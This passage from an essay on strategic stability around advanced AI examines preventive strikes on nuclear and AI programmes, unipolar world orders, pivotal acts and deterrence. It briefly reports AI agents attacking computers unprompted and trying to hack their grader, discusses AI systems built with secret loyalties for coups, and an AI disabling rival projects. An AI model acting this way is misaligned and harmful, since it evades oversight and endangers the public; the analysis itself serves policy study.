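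Policy partly determines how fast power shifts. American limits on chip sales to China, like the oil embargo on Japan, speed up a rival's relative decline. But China's army and economy can run without the best AI chips, while Japan's existing fleet needed oil to sail. The comparison would be more worrying if Chinese leaders came to believe, as Tojo did, that they had only a year or two left.

American analysts expected both the Soviet and the Chinese bombs later than they came, which suggests that a government waiting for good evidence may wait too long to attack. AI is even harder to observe than a nuclear programme. Satellites photographed the Chinese test tower more than two months before the explosion, and aircraft collected debris that revealed the type of bomb within days. A data centre is as visible as the plant at Lanzhou, but a successful training run leaves no debris, so a government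 that misjudged a rival's AI might never learn of its mistake.

Private companies develop advanced AI, whereas states owned all the weapons and ships in these cases. Private ownership could make restraint easier, because Washington could order a laboratory to stop and show Beijing that it had done so, without giving up any weapon of its own. It also makes an attack harder to carry out. Kennedy thought that China had only "a couple" of nuclear facilities, while many companies develop capable AI at many sites. An attack on them would also hit their employees and customers, which would probably make it look even worse to the rest of the world than bombing a weapons plant.

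The strongest reason to expect restraint is that today's rivals already have nuclear weapons. The United States considered attacking China in 1964, when China had none, and the Soviet Union threatened it in 1969, when it had only a few. China now has roughly 600 warheads. But in 1964 nobody in Washington thought that a Chinese bomb would take away America's ability to retaliate. A Chinese leader who thought American AI would soon take away China's ability to retaliate would have a deadline for attacking, as Tojo did, and a much larger arsenal.

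## Attacks on nuclear programmes and what they achieved

Washington and Moscow held back in those cases, but states have attacked nuclear facilities more than a dozen times since 1941. These attacks are the best evidence of how long an attack can delay a rival's technology and how the rival responds.

### When states attack, and whether it works

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) looked for every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. It compared these cases statistically with those in which no state considered an attack.

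Earlier violent conflict between the two countries, a highly authoritarian target, and clashing foreign policies each made an attack on a nuclear programme, or serious consideration of one, more likely. The estimate for violent conflict was 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. If earlier conflict made no difference, chance would produce an estimate that far from zero in only about one in 200 samples. Another team later reproduced the figure from the original data and code, which confirms the arithmetic, but the result still depends on which cases count as serious consideration.

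The United States and China fit this pattern fairly well. They fought each other in Korea in the 1950s, and their foreign policies often clash. Since only China is authoritarian, the pattern suggests that an American attack on a Chinese AI project is more likely than the reverse.

In a 2009 version of the study, Fuhrmann and Kreps reported that the prospect of military retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter attackers. However, according to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, India planned to bomb Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s but called off the raid, partly because officials feared international condemnation. The study's sample also leaves out targets with nuclear weapons, so it can't show whether the threat of nuclear retaliation deters attacks.

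In a companion study, Fuhrmann and Kreps examined whether 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007 had delayed the targets' progress toward a bomb. Peacetime attacks caused modest delays, while wartime attacks were less effective because the attackers often missed or didn't know where the important sites were. When the Gulf War began in 1991, the American target list contained two Iraqi nuclear sites, but United Nations inspectors later found more than twenty.

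Attacks on nuclear programmes worked best when they came long before the target was close to a bomb. But that is also when the evidence of danger and the legal case for an attack are weakest. The same would be true of an attack on an AI project.

### Osirak and the programme that followed

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have built several bombs and used them on Israel.

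Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, concluded that Israel's June 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor set off a secret Iraqi weapons programme. Saddam already wanted a bomb, but before the raid Iraq had no organisation, staff or budget devoted to building one. By September it had all three. The reactor had been open to international inspectors and was badly suited to making plutonium for weapons. The new programme tried to enrich uranium instead, and inspectors knew nothing about it. Ten years later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

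Defenders of the raid can point out that uranium enrichment was a slower and harder route to a bomb, and that France refused to help Iraq's nuclear programme after the raid. Iraq then lost years to poor management and outdated technology. Braut-Hegghammer blames the regime for those failures, but Israel deserves some credit for forcing Iraq onto a route where it could fail so badly. Dick Cheney, the American defence secretary during the Gulf War, thanked the Israeli pilots for making his job easier. Nobody can know whether Iraq would have had a bomb by that war if Israel had left the reactor alone.

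An attack can backfire even if it destroys everything it hits. Suppose a country needs 100 units of work to build a bomb, has done 20, and does 4 more each year. It will finish in 20 years. At that pace, a raid that destroys the first 20 units delays the bomb by five years. But if the raid leads the government to do 10 units a year, the country will finish in ten years, half the time it would have taken without the attack.

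In general, an attack backfires if it raises the target's effort by a larger proportion than

work destroyed / work that remained before the attack.

In this example, the required increase in effort is 20/80, or 25%. If the country had already done 80 units and lost them all, the increase would be 400%. But a raid that late is unlikely to destroy most of the work, because the country would have trained scientists, spare parts and probably several sites. The case for attacking late is therefore weaker than the calculation makes it seem. *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, Braut-Hegghammer's policy brief for the Belfer Center, makes a similar distinction. A country that has barely started may decide that rebuilding costs too much, while one that can already make its own nuclear fuel may speed up.

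### Syria and Stuxnet

In 2007 Israel found that Syria was secretly building a reactor at al Kibar with North Korean help. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush thought the US Air Force could easily do so, but he also thought that attacking without warning or a public justification would cause "severe blowback". Israel carried out the attack itself that September. Syria bulldozed the site and did not retaliate, and few foreign leaders complained.

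Syria had hidden the reactor from international inspectors, so protesting loudly would have drawn attention to its own violation. Israel did not publicly admit the raid until 2018, which also made it easier for President Bashar al-Assad to do nothing without looking weak. As far as anyone knows, Syria never tried to build another reactor, and civil war broke out there in 2011. An attacker could not hope for a better result, but it depended on the target being a single unfinished building and on Syria having its own reasons to keep quiet. An attack on a large data centre would be hard to keep secret because its customers would notice within minutes.

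Stuxnet is closer to the covert sabotage that forms the first step on MAIM's escalation ladder. The United States and Israel reportedly wrote this computer worm to damage the fast-spinning centrifuges that Iran used to enrich uranium at Natanz. The worm changed the centrifuges' speed until some broke, while showing the operators recordings of normal readings. Iran removed about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010, then replaced them. Estimates of the delay range from a few months to about two years, but Iran's stock of enriched uranium kept growing.

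The worm also spread to about 100,000 computers, most of which had nothing to do with Natanz, and security researchers identified it in 2010. Iran built up its own hacking forces, and American officials blamed Iranian hackers for later attacks on the websites of major American banks and for wiping about 30,000 computers at Saudi Arabia's state oil company in 2012. These attacks did a good deal of damage but did not lead to war.

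A similar attack on an AI project might quietly corrupt a training run. The engineers would have to go back to a copy saved before the attack, so the delay would depend mainly on how long they took to notice. If they noticed after 60 days, they would lose about 60 days of work. AI developers watch their training runs closely because runs often go wrong without sabotage, so a large delay would need a very subtle attack.

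### Iraq in 2003

The American invasion of Iraq shows how a government can be attacked for a programme it doesn't have. In *Known Unknowns* (2014), the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue that if rivals could see a country's decision to arm, the threat of a preventive attack would deter it from arming, and no war would follow. When rivals can't see that decision, they may attack a country that isn't arming, especially if they fear a large shift in power and expect to lose little in a war.

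In 2003, American officials were more afraid of what Saddam Hussein might do with a nuclear bomb than they had been before the terrorist attacks of September 2001, and they expected to defeat him easily. International inspectors had returned to Iraq in late 2002 and found no sign that it had revived its nuclear programme, but this did not change American policy.

Suppose a government thinks there is a 40% chance that its rival has a secret nuclear programme, and that inspectors would miss such a programme 60% of the time. If they find nothing, the chance falls only to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.6), or about 29%. If the government thinks a nuclear-armed rival would do it five times as much harm as a war, it will attack whenever the chance is above 20%, so it could still invade a rival that has no programme and has passed every inspection.

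After the 2003 invasion, American investigators concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had made no concerted effort to restart it. The war therefore did not delay an Iraqi bomb. It killed about 4,500 American troops and well over 100,000 Iraqis. Its effect on other governments was mixed. Libya agreed to give up its nuclear programme in December 2003, while North Korea went on to test a bomb in 2006 and has often cited Iraq as a reason for keeping its weapons.

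An AI laboratory could end up in Iraq's position, since it can't easily prove that it has no secret model.

### Iran since June 2025

Iran's nuclear programme was a harder target than Iraq's or Syria's. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran’s Nuclear Facilities*, doubted that bombing it would work, because Iran had spread its facilities out, might be hiding others, and had the expertise to rebuild. They also thought an attack was less likely than news coverage suggested, since Israel and Iran had never fought each other directly. The two countries first did so in 2024, when they exchanged air and missile strikes.

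On 13 June 2025 Israel began bombing Iran, and the United States joined nine days later. The 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants Iran was known to be running (Murphy 2026, *Explainer-The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme*). The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities for the United Nations, had no credible sign of a coordinated weapons programme. But Iran was enriching uranium to 60%, a short step from the roughly 90% needed for weapons.

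Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel, killing about 30 people. It also fired at an American air base in Qatar, but gave enough warning that nobody there died. The fighting stopped the next day.

American officials disagreed about how long the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear programme. Within days, a leaked Defense Intelligence Agency assessment put the delay at a few months, while Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth spoke of years and President Trump of decades. The Pentagon's spokesman later estimated one to two years (Croucher, 2026, *Iran's real fortification at Pickaxe Mountain is doubt*). Part of the disagreement may be about what to measure, since rebuilding an industrial enrichment plant takes years, but turning uranium already enriched to 60% into material for a bomb takes much less time and equipment.

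Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60% when the bombing began, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that the IAEA has not been able to check the stockpile since. Much of it is probably in tunnels at Isfahan.

The bombing also left the attackers with less information about Iran's nuclear programme. On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit on 13 June, the day the bombing began. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Iran has not let inspectors back into any of the bombed sites.

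Israel and the United States believe that Iran then moved thousands of centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex near Natanz. Its halls are at least 100 metres underground, while the heaviest American bunker-busting bomb reportedly reaches about 60. *Why the US and Israel have not struck Iran's Pickaxe Mountain* (Ben-Yishai, 2026) reports that Western intelligence had tracked the movement of centrifuges into the mountain since autumn 2025. According to the article, an attack would need proof of nuclear activity there, more of the heavy bombs, and aim accurate to within metres. CSIS has watched the site by satellite for six years but can't tell whether the centrifuges are inside.

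The second round of strikes, which the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026, was much larger. It killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and hit command posts, air defences, missile sites and airfields. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that it also hit nuclear facilities. Iran attacked data centres in the Gulf and closed the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil. Fuel and other goods became more expensive in the United States, and Vice President JD Vance blamed the war for Republican losses in the November midterm elections.

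In June the United States and Iran agreed on a memorandum under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium and the United States would waive sanctions, according to Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026). It is unclear whether this ended the war. Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) treats the memorandum as the end of the war, but in October Vance was still discussing terms for ending what Reuters called a seven-month war. In November Trump said that the United States didn't need a deal, and Iran told the IAEA that it would not discuss inspections while under threat of attack. The agency has seen vehicles coming and going at the Isfahan tunnels, and Iran may be moving its uranium.

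Braut-Hegghammer warned in 2011 that an attack on Iran could drive its programme underground, give outsiders a false sense of security, and unite Iranian leaders behind building a bomb. The programme seems to have gone underground. The attack also gave outsiders a false sense of security for a while, since Trump declared the enrichment plants "obliterated" and sixteen months later was considering another strike. There is no public evidence that Iranian leaders have united behind building a bomb. But Khamenei had ruled that Islam forbids nuclear weapons, and his successors may not feel bound by that ruling. Without inspectors, outsiders might not learn of a decision to build a bomb until late.

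Trump said in November that he would bomb Iran again because "long term, it's the only answer". If each attack delays Iran's nuclear programme by a year or two but doesn't remove its uranium, he may have to attack again. CSIS calls a policy of bombing Iran every few months unsustainable.

### Delay, retaliation and resolve

| Attack | Delay gained | Retaliation | Effect on resolve |
|---|---|---|---|
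| Iraq, 1981 | Disputed | None at the time | Secret weapons programme within months |
| Syria, 2007 | Apparently permanent | None | No known attempt to rebuild |
| Stuxnet | Months to two years | Probably later hacking | Iran kept expanding enrichment |
| Iraq, 2003 | None, as there was no programme | Years of insurgency | Government overthrown |
| Iran, 2025 | Estimates from months to decades | Missiles at Israel and a US base | Inspectors shut out, equipment apparently hidden |
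| Iran, 2026 | Unknown | Strait closed, attacks across the Gulf | No known decision to build a bomb |

Retaliation grew with the size of the attack. The two quietest operations, in Syria and at Natanz, drew either no response or one the attackers could easily tolerate. When the attackers killed Iran's leader, Iran retaliated with nearly everything it had. This weakly supports the idea that a small attack can avoid escalation, although six cases are too few to establish a pattern.

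None of the countries attacked could retaliate with nuclear weapons, and the attackers knew it. The closest case to an exception was in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq fired Scud missiles at Dimona, the centre of Israel's undeclared nuclear weapons programme. The missiles landed far from the site, and Israel stayed out of the war. Israel's restraint after a failed attack by a country that was already losing a war gives little reason to think that China would tolerate a successful attack.

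### Reactors and data centres

Iraq had only one reactor like Osirak and Syria had only one like al Kibar, and neither country could have replaced its reactor without foreign help. A data centre is more like the plant at Natanz, which contained thousands of similar machines that Iran could replace or move. A data centre also takes much less time to build than a reactor. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI turned an empty factory in Memphis into one of the world's largest AI data centres in 122 days.

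A data centre's chips are harder to replace than its building, especially for China, because of American export controls. One of the main benefits Israel got from bombing Osirak was that a foreign supplier stopped helping Iraq. Export controls already give the United States that benefit against China, so an American raid would gain less in this respect than Israel's did.

The product of an AI project is also much harder to destroy than enriched uranium. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run it. A trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. An ordinary connection of 10 gigabits per second could send them to another city in about 27 minutes, whereas Iran has to move its uranium in vehicles that satellites can photograph. Copying weights also leaves the originals in place, so an attacker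 could never be sure of having destroyed every copy.

A copy of a model's weights is useless without chips, much as 60% uranium is useless without centrifuges, but in both cases the last step needs far less equipment than the earlier ones. About a dozen of the chips that AI companies were buying in 2025 have enough memory to hold a trillion-weight model. Those chips would be enough to ask the model for a weapon design or have it search for software flaws, but not to run thousands of copies doing research. So bombing large data centres could stop an intelligence recursion even if the weights survived, as long as the attacker hit enough of them.

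Lost AI work also gets easier to redo over time. Enriching a kilogram of uranium takes as much physical effort as it did in 1981, but AI developers keep finding ways to train models with less computing power. If the amount they need falls by two thirds each year, a training run that an attack wiped out after six months would take only two months to repeat a year later on the same number of chips. On the other hand, a year's delay is longer than the whole American lead over China, though it is short compared with the decades Iran has spent on its programme.

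An attack may affect the two countries' resolve differently. Suppose a project is six months from finishing and an attack destroys three months of work. By the earlier formula, the attack backfires if the target increases its effort by more than 50%. The leading American companies would struggle to do that quickly, because they are already spending about as much as they can raise. China has more room to increase its effort. If most specialists are right that Beijing sees AI as a useful general technology and is not racing to build AGI, its position resembles Iraq's in early 1981, when Saddam wanted a bomb but had not organised his government to build one. An American attack might persuade China's leaders to start racing, although a shortage of chips would limit how fast they could speed up.

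## Whether one dominant power would bring peace

Most attacks on nuclear programmes only delayed them, but a successful pivotal act would leave one government, company or AI system able to stop everyone else's AI projects indefinitely. Some theorists think a world with one dominant power would be safer than one with rivals, perhaps even for the countries that lost.

### Why one power might keep the peace

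*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) describes the extreme case, a singleton, which is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control major matters such as taxes and territory. A singleton could be a dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that did little except keep order. Any of these could end arms races. In the first RAND example, both countries raced although both would have done better by holding back. An enforcer that could fine either country more than 24 for accelerating would make restraint the better choice for each, whatever the other did.

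Hegemonic stability theory makes a milder claim. The economic historian Charles Kindleberger argued in 1973 that the Depression was so severe partly because Britain could no longer stabilize the world economy and the United States would not. Gilpin (1988), in *The Theory of Hegemonic War*, applied similar reasoning to war, starting from Thucydides' account of Athens and Sparta. He argued that the international system is stable while it is clear which state is strongest, and that the great wars come when a rising state upsets the ranking.

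Wohlforth (1999) argued in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* that the United States had been so far ahead since the Soviet collapse that its position was durable and peaceful. No other state could hope to win a war or a long rivalry against it, he reasoned, so none would start one, and the United States had the means and the motive to calm disputes among other states. He thought the main danger was that the United States would lose interest.

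These arguments describe the world after one power has become dominant. Bostrom warned that creating a singleton by force would be risky if its opponents still had significant power, as they would at the time of a pivotal act.

### Amodei's coalition of democracies

In 2024 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that a coalition of democracies should take the lead in AI. *The Hopium Wars*, by the physicist Max Tegmark, quotes the central passage. The coalition would secure its chip supply, improve its AI quickly and keep chips from its adversaries. It would use military superiority as pressure and offer a share of AI's benefits, until its adversaries found it better to stop competing. Amodei hoped this could lead to an "eternal 1991".

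In June 2026 Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He proposed a coalition, ideally including the whole world, whose members would share chips and defend each other while keeping full authority over their own affairs. A month earlier, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) had set a goal of a 12-to-24-month lead. Anthropic thinks a close race would be worse, because companies would test models less before release and governments would be afraid to regulate them. It also expects China to be more willing to discuss safety if the United States is far ahead. Anthropic would profit from weaker Chinese competitors, so its argument should be checked carefully, though it could still be right.

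The coalition relies on persuasion more than a pivotal act does, but it still has a commitment problem, because nothing would force it to keep sharing once China had given up competing. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, thinks Beijing will not accept a deal to slow AI that leaves it permanently in second place. If the American lead grew from a few months to two years by 2028, the shift might be fast enough to tempt China to attack early.

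In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) has since asked for a slower pace as well as a lead, though he still rejects a pause. He wants Washington to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Slowing down would shrink the American lead unless China slowed down too. If American companies worked at half speed and Chinese ones did not, a six-month lead would disappear in a year.

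### Wars with only one great power

Nuno Monteiro accepted that great powers can't fight each other when there is only one, but he pointed out in *Unrest Assured* that the United States had been at war for 13 of the 22 years since the end of the Cold War. In a world with two superpowers, a small state threatened by one could look to the other for protection. With only one, a state that distrusts it must either give in or arm itself, and arming may provoke an attack. The dominant power can't easily reassure anyone, since little stops it from changing its mind. It may also be tempted to remake the world to suit itself, as the United States tried to do in Afghanistan and Iraq. If it withdraws, the other major powers may fight each other.

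The first two rows of the table are Monteiro's figures. A great-power year is one year of one great power's existence, so six great powers add six great-power years each calendar year. The last row is his count of wars divided by the number of calendar years.

| | Several great powers, 1816–1945 | Two, 1946–89 | One, 1990–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of great-power years spent at war | 18% | 16% | 59% |
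| Wars per great-power year | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Wars involving a great power, per calendar year | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.18 |

The recent period looks worst in the first two rows largely because there was only one great power to count. Per calendar year, it had fewer such wars than the period before 1945, though more than the Cold War. Wohlforth (2012), in *Article Review 17*, called Monteiro's measure "a very convoluted way to say 'Iraq and Afghanistan'". He replied that the world had never been more peaceful, whether judged by the number of wars, the number of deaths or the cost of armies. Terhalle (2011), in *Is Unipolarity Peaceful?*, also thought Monteiro was too gloomy, and said he had neglected how domestic politics affects whom the dominant power attacks.

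Wohlforth conceded that peace among the major powers depends on the strongest one choosing to stay involved, and that his theory had said little about small states. Two decades of one country's behaviour can't settle the matter. But both men expect fewer wars between great powers when a single power dominates, which is a strong point in its favour for anyone who mainly fears nuclear war.

An AI monopoly might not prevent war between great powers. Monteiro argued in *Theory of Unipolar Politics* that American dominance could last in a nuclear world, provided the United States stayed militarily engaged and let its competitors' economies grow. A country with nuclear weapons and a growing economy has little reason to challenge the leader, but a permanent ban on its AI would give it one.

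Monteiro's theory doesn't cover a winner strong enough to control every other state's foreign policy, and such a winner might well prevent war. The danger then is bad government with no outside check. Suppose any government has a 20% chance of becoming a tyranny. Among twenty independent countries, about four would become tyrannies, and their people could flee to the other countries or follow their example. A singleton would have the same 20% chance, but if it became a tyranny, everyone would live under it. Bostrom thinks surveillance and mind control could make that tyranny permanent.

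### What the atomic monopoly could compel

The closest historical test is the American monopoly on atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949. Monteiro doesn't count those years as unipolar, because the Soviet army was the strongest in Eurasia. This makes the period a more useful comparison, since a country with a monopoly on advanced AI would also face rivals with a different kind of power, such as China with its nuclear weapons.

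The United States got little out of its nuclear monopoly. Secretary of State James Byrnes hoped the bomb would make Moscow easier to deal with, but at a conference in London in September 1945 the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, joked about the bomb in Byrnes's pocket and made no important concessions. The Soviet Union went on to impose communist governments across eastern Europe. It did withdraw its troops from northern Iran in 1946, and President Truman later said he had sent Stalin an ultimatum, but historians have found no record of one.

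In June 1948, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the Soviet Union cut the roads, railways and canals to West Berlin, where about two million people lived. The United States had about fifty of the bombs. Truman sent about sixty B-29s to Britain, the type of bomber that had destroyed Hiroshima, although these weren't equipped to carry atomic bombs. The blockade lasted another ten months. Stalin lifted it in May 1949, after Western aircraft had supplied the city through the winter and a Western counter-blockade had hurt the Soviet zone of Germany. Soviet forces never shot down the transport planes, perhaps because they feared a war. The atomic monopoly may therefore have helped the Americans stay in Berlin, but it didn't make Stalin reopen the roads.

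The Baruch Plan was meant to replace the American monopoly on atomic bombs with international control. In March 1946 an American committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed that an international authority should own the uranium mines and run the dangerous plants, because inspectors alone couldn't reliably keep civilian work from turning into weapons work. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations that June, added a rule that no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted the bombs banned and destroyed first. In December ten of the twelve countries on the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet agreement.

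Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. If the Soviet Union had stopped its research and the arrangement had then collapsed, the Americans would still have had their bombs and the knowledge to build more. If the Americans had destroyed their bombs first, they would have had to trust a closed country not to build its own in secret. Stalin's order in August 1945 for an all-out effort to build a bomb probably mattered more. The American monopoly gave him a strong reason to build one, and he may never have intended to accept any plan that would have stopped him.

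A lead in AI might be more useful than the bomb for making demands. Nobody would destroy Moscow over access to Berlin, but a country whose AI could switch off one power station at a time could make threats in proportion to small demands. But China could respond with nuclear weapons, which Stalin did not yet have during the Berlin blockade.

### Policing the world afterwards

The winner of an AI race would also have to keep preventing new projects, and this would get harder every year. If a dangerous training run needs 100,000 chips today and the required computing power falls by two thirds each year, as in the earlier example, the same run would need about 400 chips in five years and two in ten. A ban would slow the research behind such savings, but even if the requirement only halved every two years, fewer than 100 chips would be enough after twenty years. An enforcer that started by monitoring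 large data centres would therefore end up having to search offices and homes.

A dominant power might have to watch individuals for other reasons too. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that war between great powers is a smaller threat from AGI than small groups using it to make weapons of mass destruction or turn people against each other on a huge scale. This is a good argument for some kind of global police, but it also means their surveillance would have to be extensive.

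The enforcer would sometimes have to use force. If each raid on a nuclear-armed country carried the 3.6% risk of nuclear war used earlier, ten raids would carry a combined risk of about 31%. The enforcer also could not withdraw when it no longer wanted the role, because the AI race would start again among countries that had seen what happens to the losers.

Thomas Cederborg, who writes on alignment, argues that even perfect enforcement might not provide much time. In his example, an AI permanently shuts down every competing project and ensures that its designers achieve whatever goal they choose. But pressure from within the winning group forces them to launch a far more powerful AI soon afterwards, so they must choose its goal in a hurry. Only one of the goals they are considering is bad, because it combines everybody's wishes using a formula with a flaw nobody has noticed. If its supporters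 win the political argument, the new AI gives people long and happy lives but gently encourages the population to shrink, and within a few dozen generations humanity dies out without anyone minding. Cederborg concludes that people should study possible goals now rather than count on having time after a pivotal act.

His example is elaborate, but such pressure could easily arise in a real government. A victorious American president would face an election within four years. Officials who feared what their successors might do with the system could decide to settle its goals before leaving office.

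### Turning the power on its own country

The winner's own citizens would be in danger too. In a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a coup normally needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, but AI could do their work instead. Leaders could have AI systems built to be loyal to them personally. Developers could build secret loyalties into systems that the government later adopted. Or a small group could keep the best AI for hacking, planning and weapons design to itself.

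A plot that needs 1,000 people, each with a 1% chance of exposing it, will almost certainly fail. If AI reduces that number to ten, the plot has about a 90% chance of staying secret. A secret project to carry out a pivotal act would already have a small staff, exclusive access to the best system and experience in hiding its work.

Amodei shares the concern, warning that an automated drone army might obey illegal orders that human soldiers would refuse. He suggests giving judges or a legal panel an off switch. He also worries about companies, citing the East India Company, and doubts that it would be safe to entrust such AI entirely to either a government or a company. Outside oversight would be awkward for a pivotal act, which depends on speed and surprise, because a foreign government might learn of the plan from any judge or legislator who knew enough to stop it.

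### If nobody controls the AI

So far this section has assumed that the winner is a group of people. Tegmark argues that the United States and China are in "not an arms race but a suicide race", because both lose if either builds AGI before anyone knows how to control it. At the even odds of disaster used earlier, the winner gains nothing on average. If the loser's payoff is -50 under a rival's dominance and -100 in a disaster, its expected payoff is -75. Both would do at least as well if neither built AGI. Tegmark considers it highly unlikely that anyone will learn to control AGI in time if companies keep racing, whereas Amodei believes that they can build it safely.

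However, Amodei has become more worried about the pace of AI development. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) describes an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. A swarm of AI agents attacked computers without being asked to, sacrificed themselves for the good of the group, and tried to hack the system that graded their work. The damage was small, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet. An AI built to disable every rival project would need much the same skills, and its makers would have to trust it to stop where they told it to.

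### Could the target tell a ban from a conquest?

An act that only stopped AI would disable data centres and leave the target's government, army and trade alone. China might just about tolerate this if it were sure that nothing worse would follow. But a conqueror would probably also start with the data centres, since the target's AI would be one of its best defences. If Chinese officials had thought a ban on AI and a conquest equally likely, and believed a conqueror would attack the data centres first 90% of the time, the attack would lower their estimated chance of conquest only from 50% to about 47%.

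Even a winner that wanted nothing except a ban could end up dominating the countries it had banned from advanced AI. If it kept using AI and its economy grew by 20% a year while theirs grew by 3%, the ratio of its economy to theirs would grow about 4.6-fold in ten years. It could then make other demands. Whether the ban leads to subjugation therefore depends partly on whether the winner gives up advanced AI as well. But the winner would probably need to keep the system that enforces the ban, much as the Americans proposed in 1946 to keep their atomic bombs until the controls were working.

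Other countries could learn more from what the winner did next. If it closed its own research projects, stayed out of military networks and let foreigners inspect the enforcing system, they would have some reason to believe it. A later government might still use the system differently. This evidence would also take months to gather, while a government that feared losing its missiles might have only days to decide whether to use them.

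## Ways to reduce the pressure to act or attack

A government with only days to decide has to rely on the defences, agreements and hotlines it already has. Some proposals for setting these up in advance would make an attack less worthwhile, and others would make a rival's promises easier to believe or its progress easier to see. A few would have many countries carry out the pivotal act together.

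### Making an attack fail or not pay

In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller describes three ways to discourage an attack on an AI project. A state can protect the project so that an attack would probably fail, threaten to retaliate, or make the status quo attractive enough that its rival prefers not to attack.

A state can protect its AI sites by hiding them, hardening them against missiles and hackers, and spreading the work across several locations. These defences work even if the rival distrusts everything the state says. But the state has to pay for them in advance, and an attacker can look for unprotected weak points, such as a power line or an engineer with debts. Private companies may also resist security measures that slow their work.

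Attacks that carry little downside for the attacker are especially hard to deter with better protection. Suppose a state would gain 100 from stopping a rival's project. It would lose 40 by launching a missile raid, including the likely retaliation, and 1 by launching a covert cyberattack. If either has a 60% chance of success, both are worthwhile. If better protection cuts that chance to 10%, the raid no longer makes sense, but the expected gain from the cyberattack is still ten times the loss. To deter the cyberattack, the defender would have to push its chance of success below 1%.

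The threat of retaliation can deter a large, obvious attack, but it does little against an attacker that expects to stay anonymous. Mueller also doubts that destroying the attacker's own AI project would punish it enough, because a state that is losing the race might gladly sacrifice its project to destroy the leader's. Building data centres near towns could make the threat more believable, because a strike on them would look more likely to escalate, but MAIM's stabilising measures include building them away from towns.

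Reassurance could include joint research between companies, or openness about what each side is building, but Mueller thinks it would be difficult between Washington and Beijing at present. A rival trusts actions more than words, so a state that is racing hard will struggle to look harmless. Rewards work best when they continue only as long as the other side behaves well, so a steady supply of chips would be better than a single large gift. But sharing technology makes the rival more capable of attacking.

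RAND has since published a strategy based mostly on protection. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare counters to the weapons that a rival's AI might produce, instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. The aim is to avoid disaster however AGI arrives. A country that can survive coming second has less to fear from a rival's success. In the earlier bargaining model, a state that expected its chance of winning a war to fall by 0.1 instead of 0.5 would attack only if the war cost a tenth as much.

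Defences against a rival's AI breakthrough mainly reassure the country that builds them. American defences might also limit the damage from Chinese retaliation, which would give Beijing a new reason to worry.

Rideout also conflicts directly with MAIM, which depends on AI projects staying exposed to sabotage. Mueller points out that deliberately exposing the American industry would be hard anyway, because several private companies own it and it has a lot of spare capacity. A partial compromise would be to harden nuclear command systems, power grids and banks first, and to leave the largest training sites above ground. Making missiles harder to hack does not help a country win an AI race, so it should alarm a rival less than burying a data centre would. Better methods of tracing cyberattacks are also useful because they strengthen deterrence without threatening anyone.

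### Making promises believable

Mazarr proposes roughly the reverse of MAIM. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and would avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that look like an attempt to subjugate anyone. Because the two governments don't trust each other enough to rely on promises alone, he would also have the United States gather better intelligence on Chinese AI, invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind, and above all build a society that can absorb attacks and accidents. He also wants each side to be able to retaliate after an attack, as in the Cold War.

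In 1988 India and Pakistan agreed not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and they have exchanged lists of the sites every January since 1992, through several crises. The agreement is modest, but because of it each side knows which attacks the other would consider outrageous. A similar agreement listing data centres could do the same for missile strikes. It would do much less about malware, since a state can break a promise not to use it without anyone being sure that it has.

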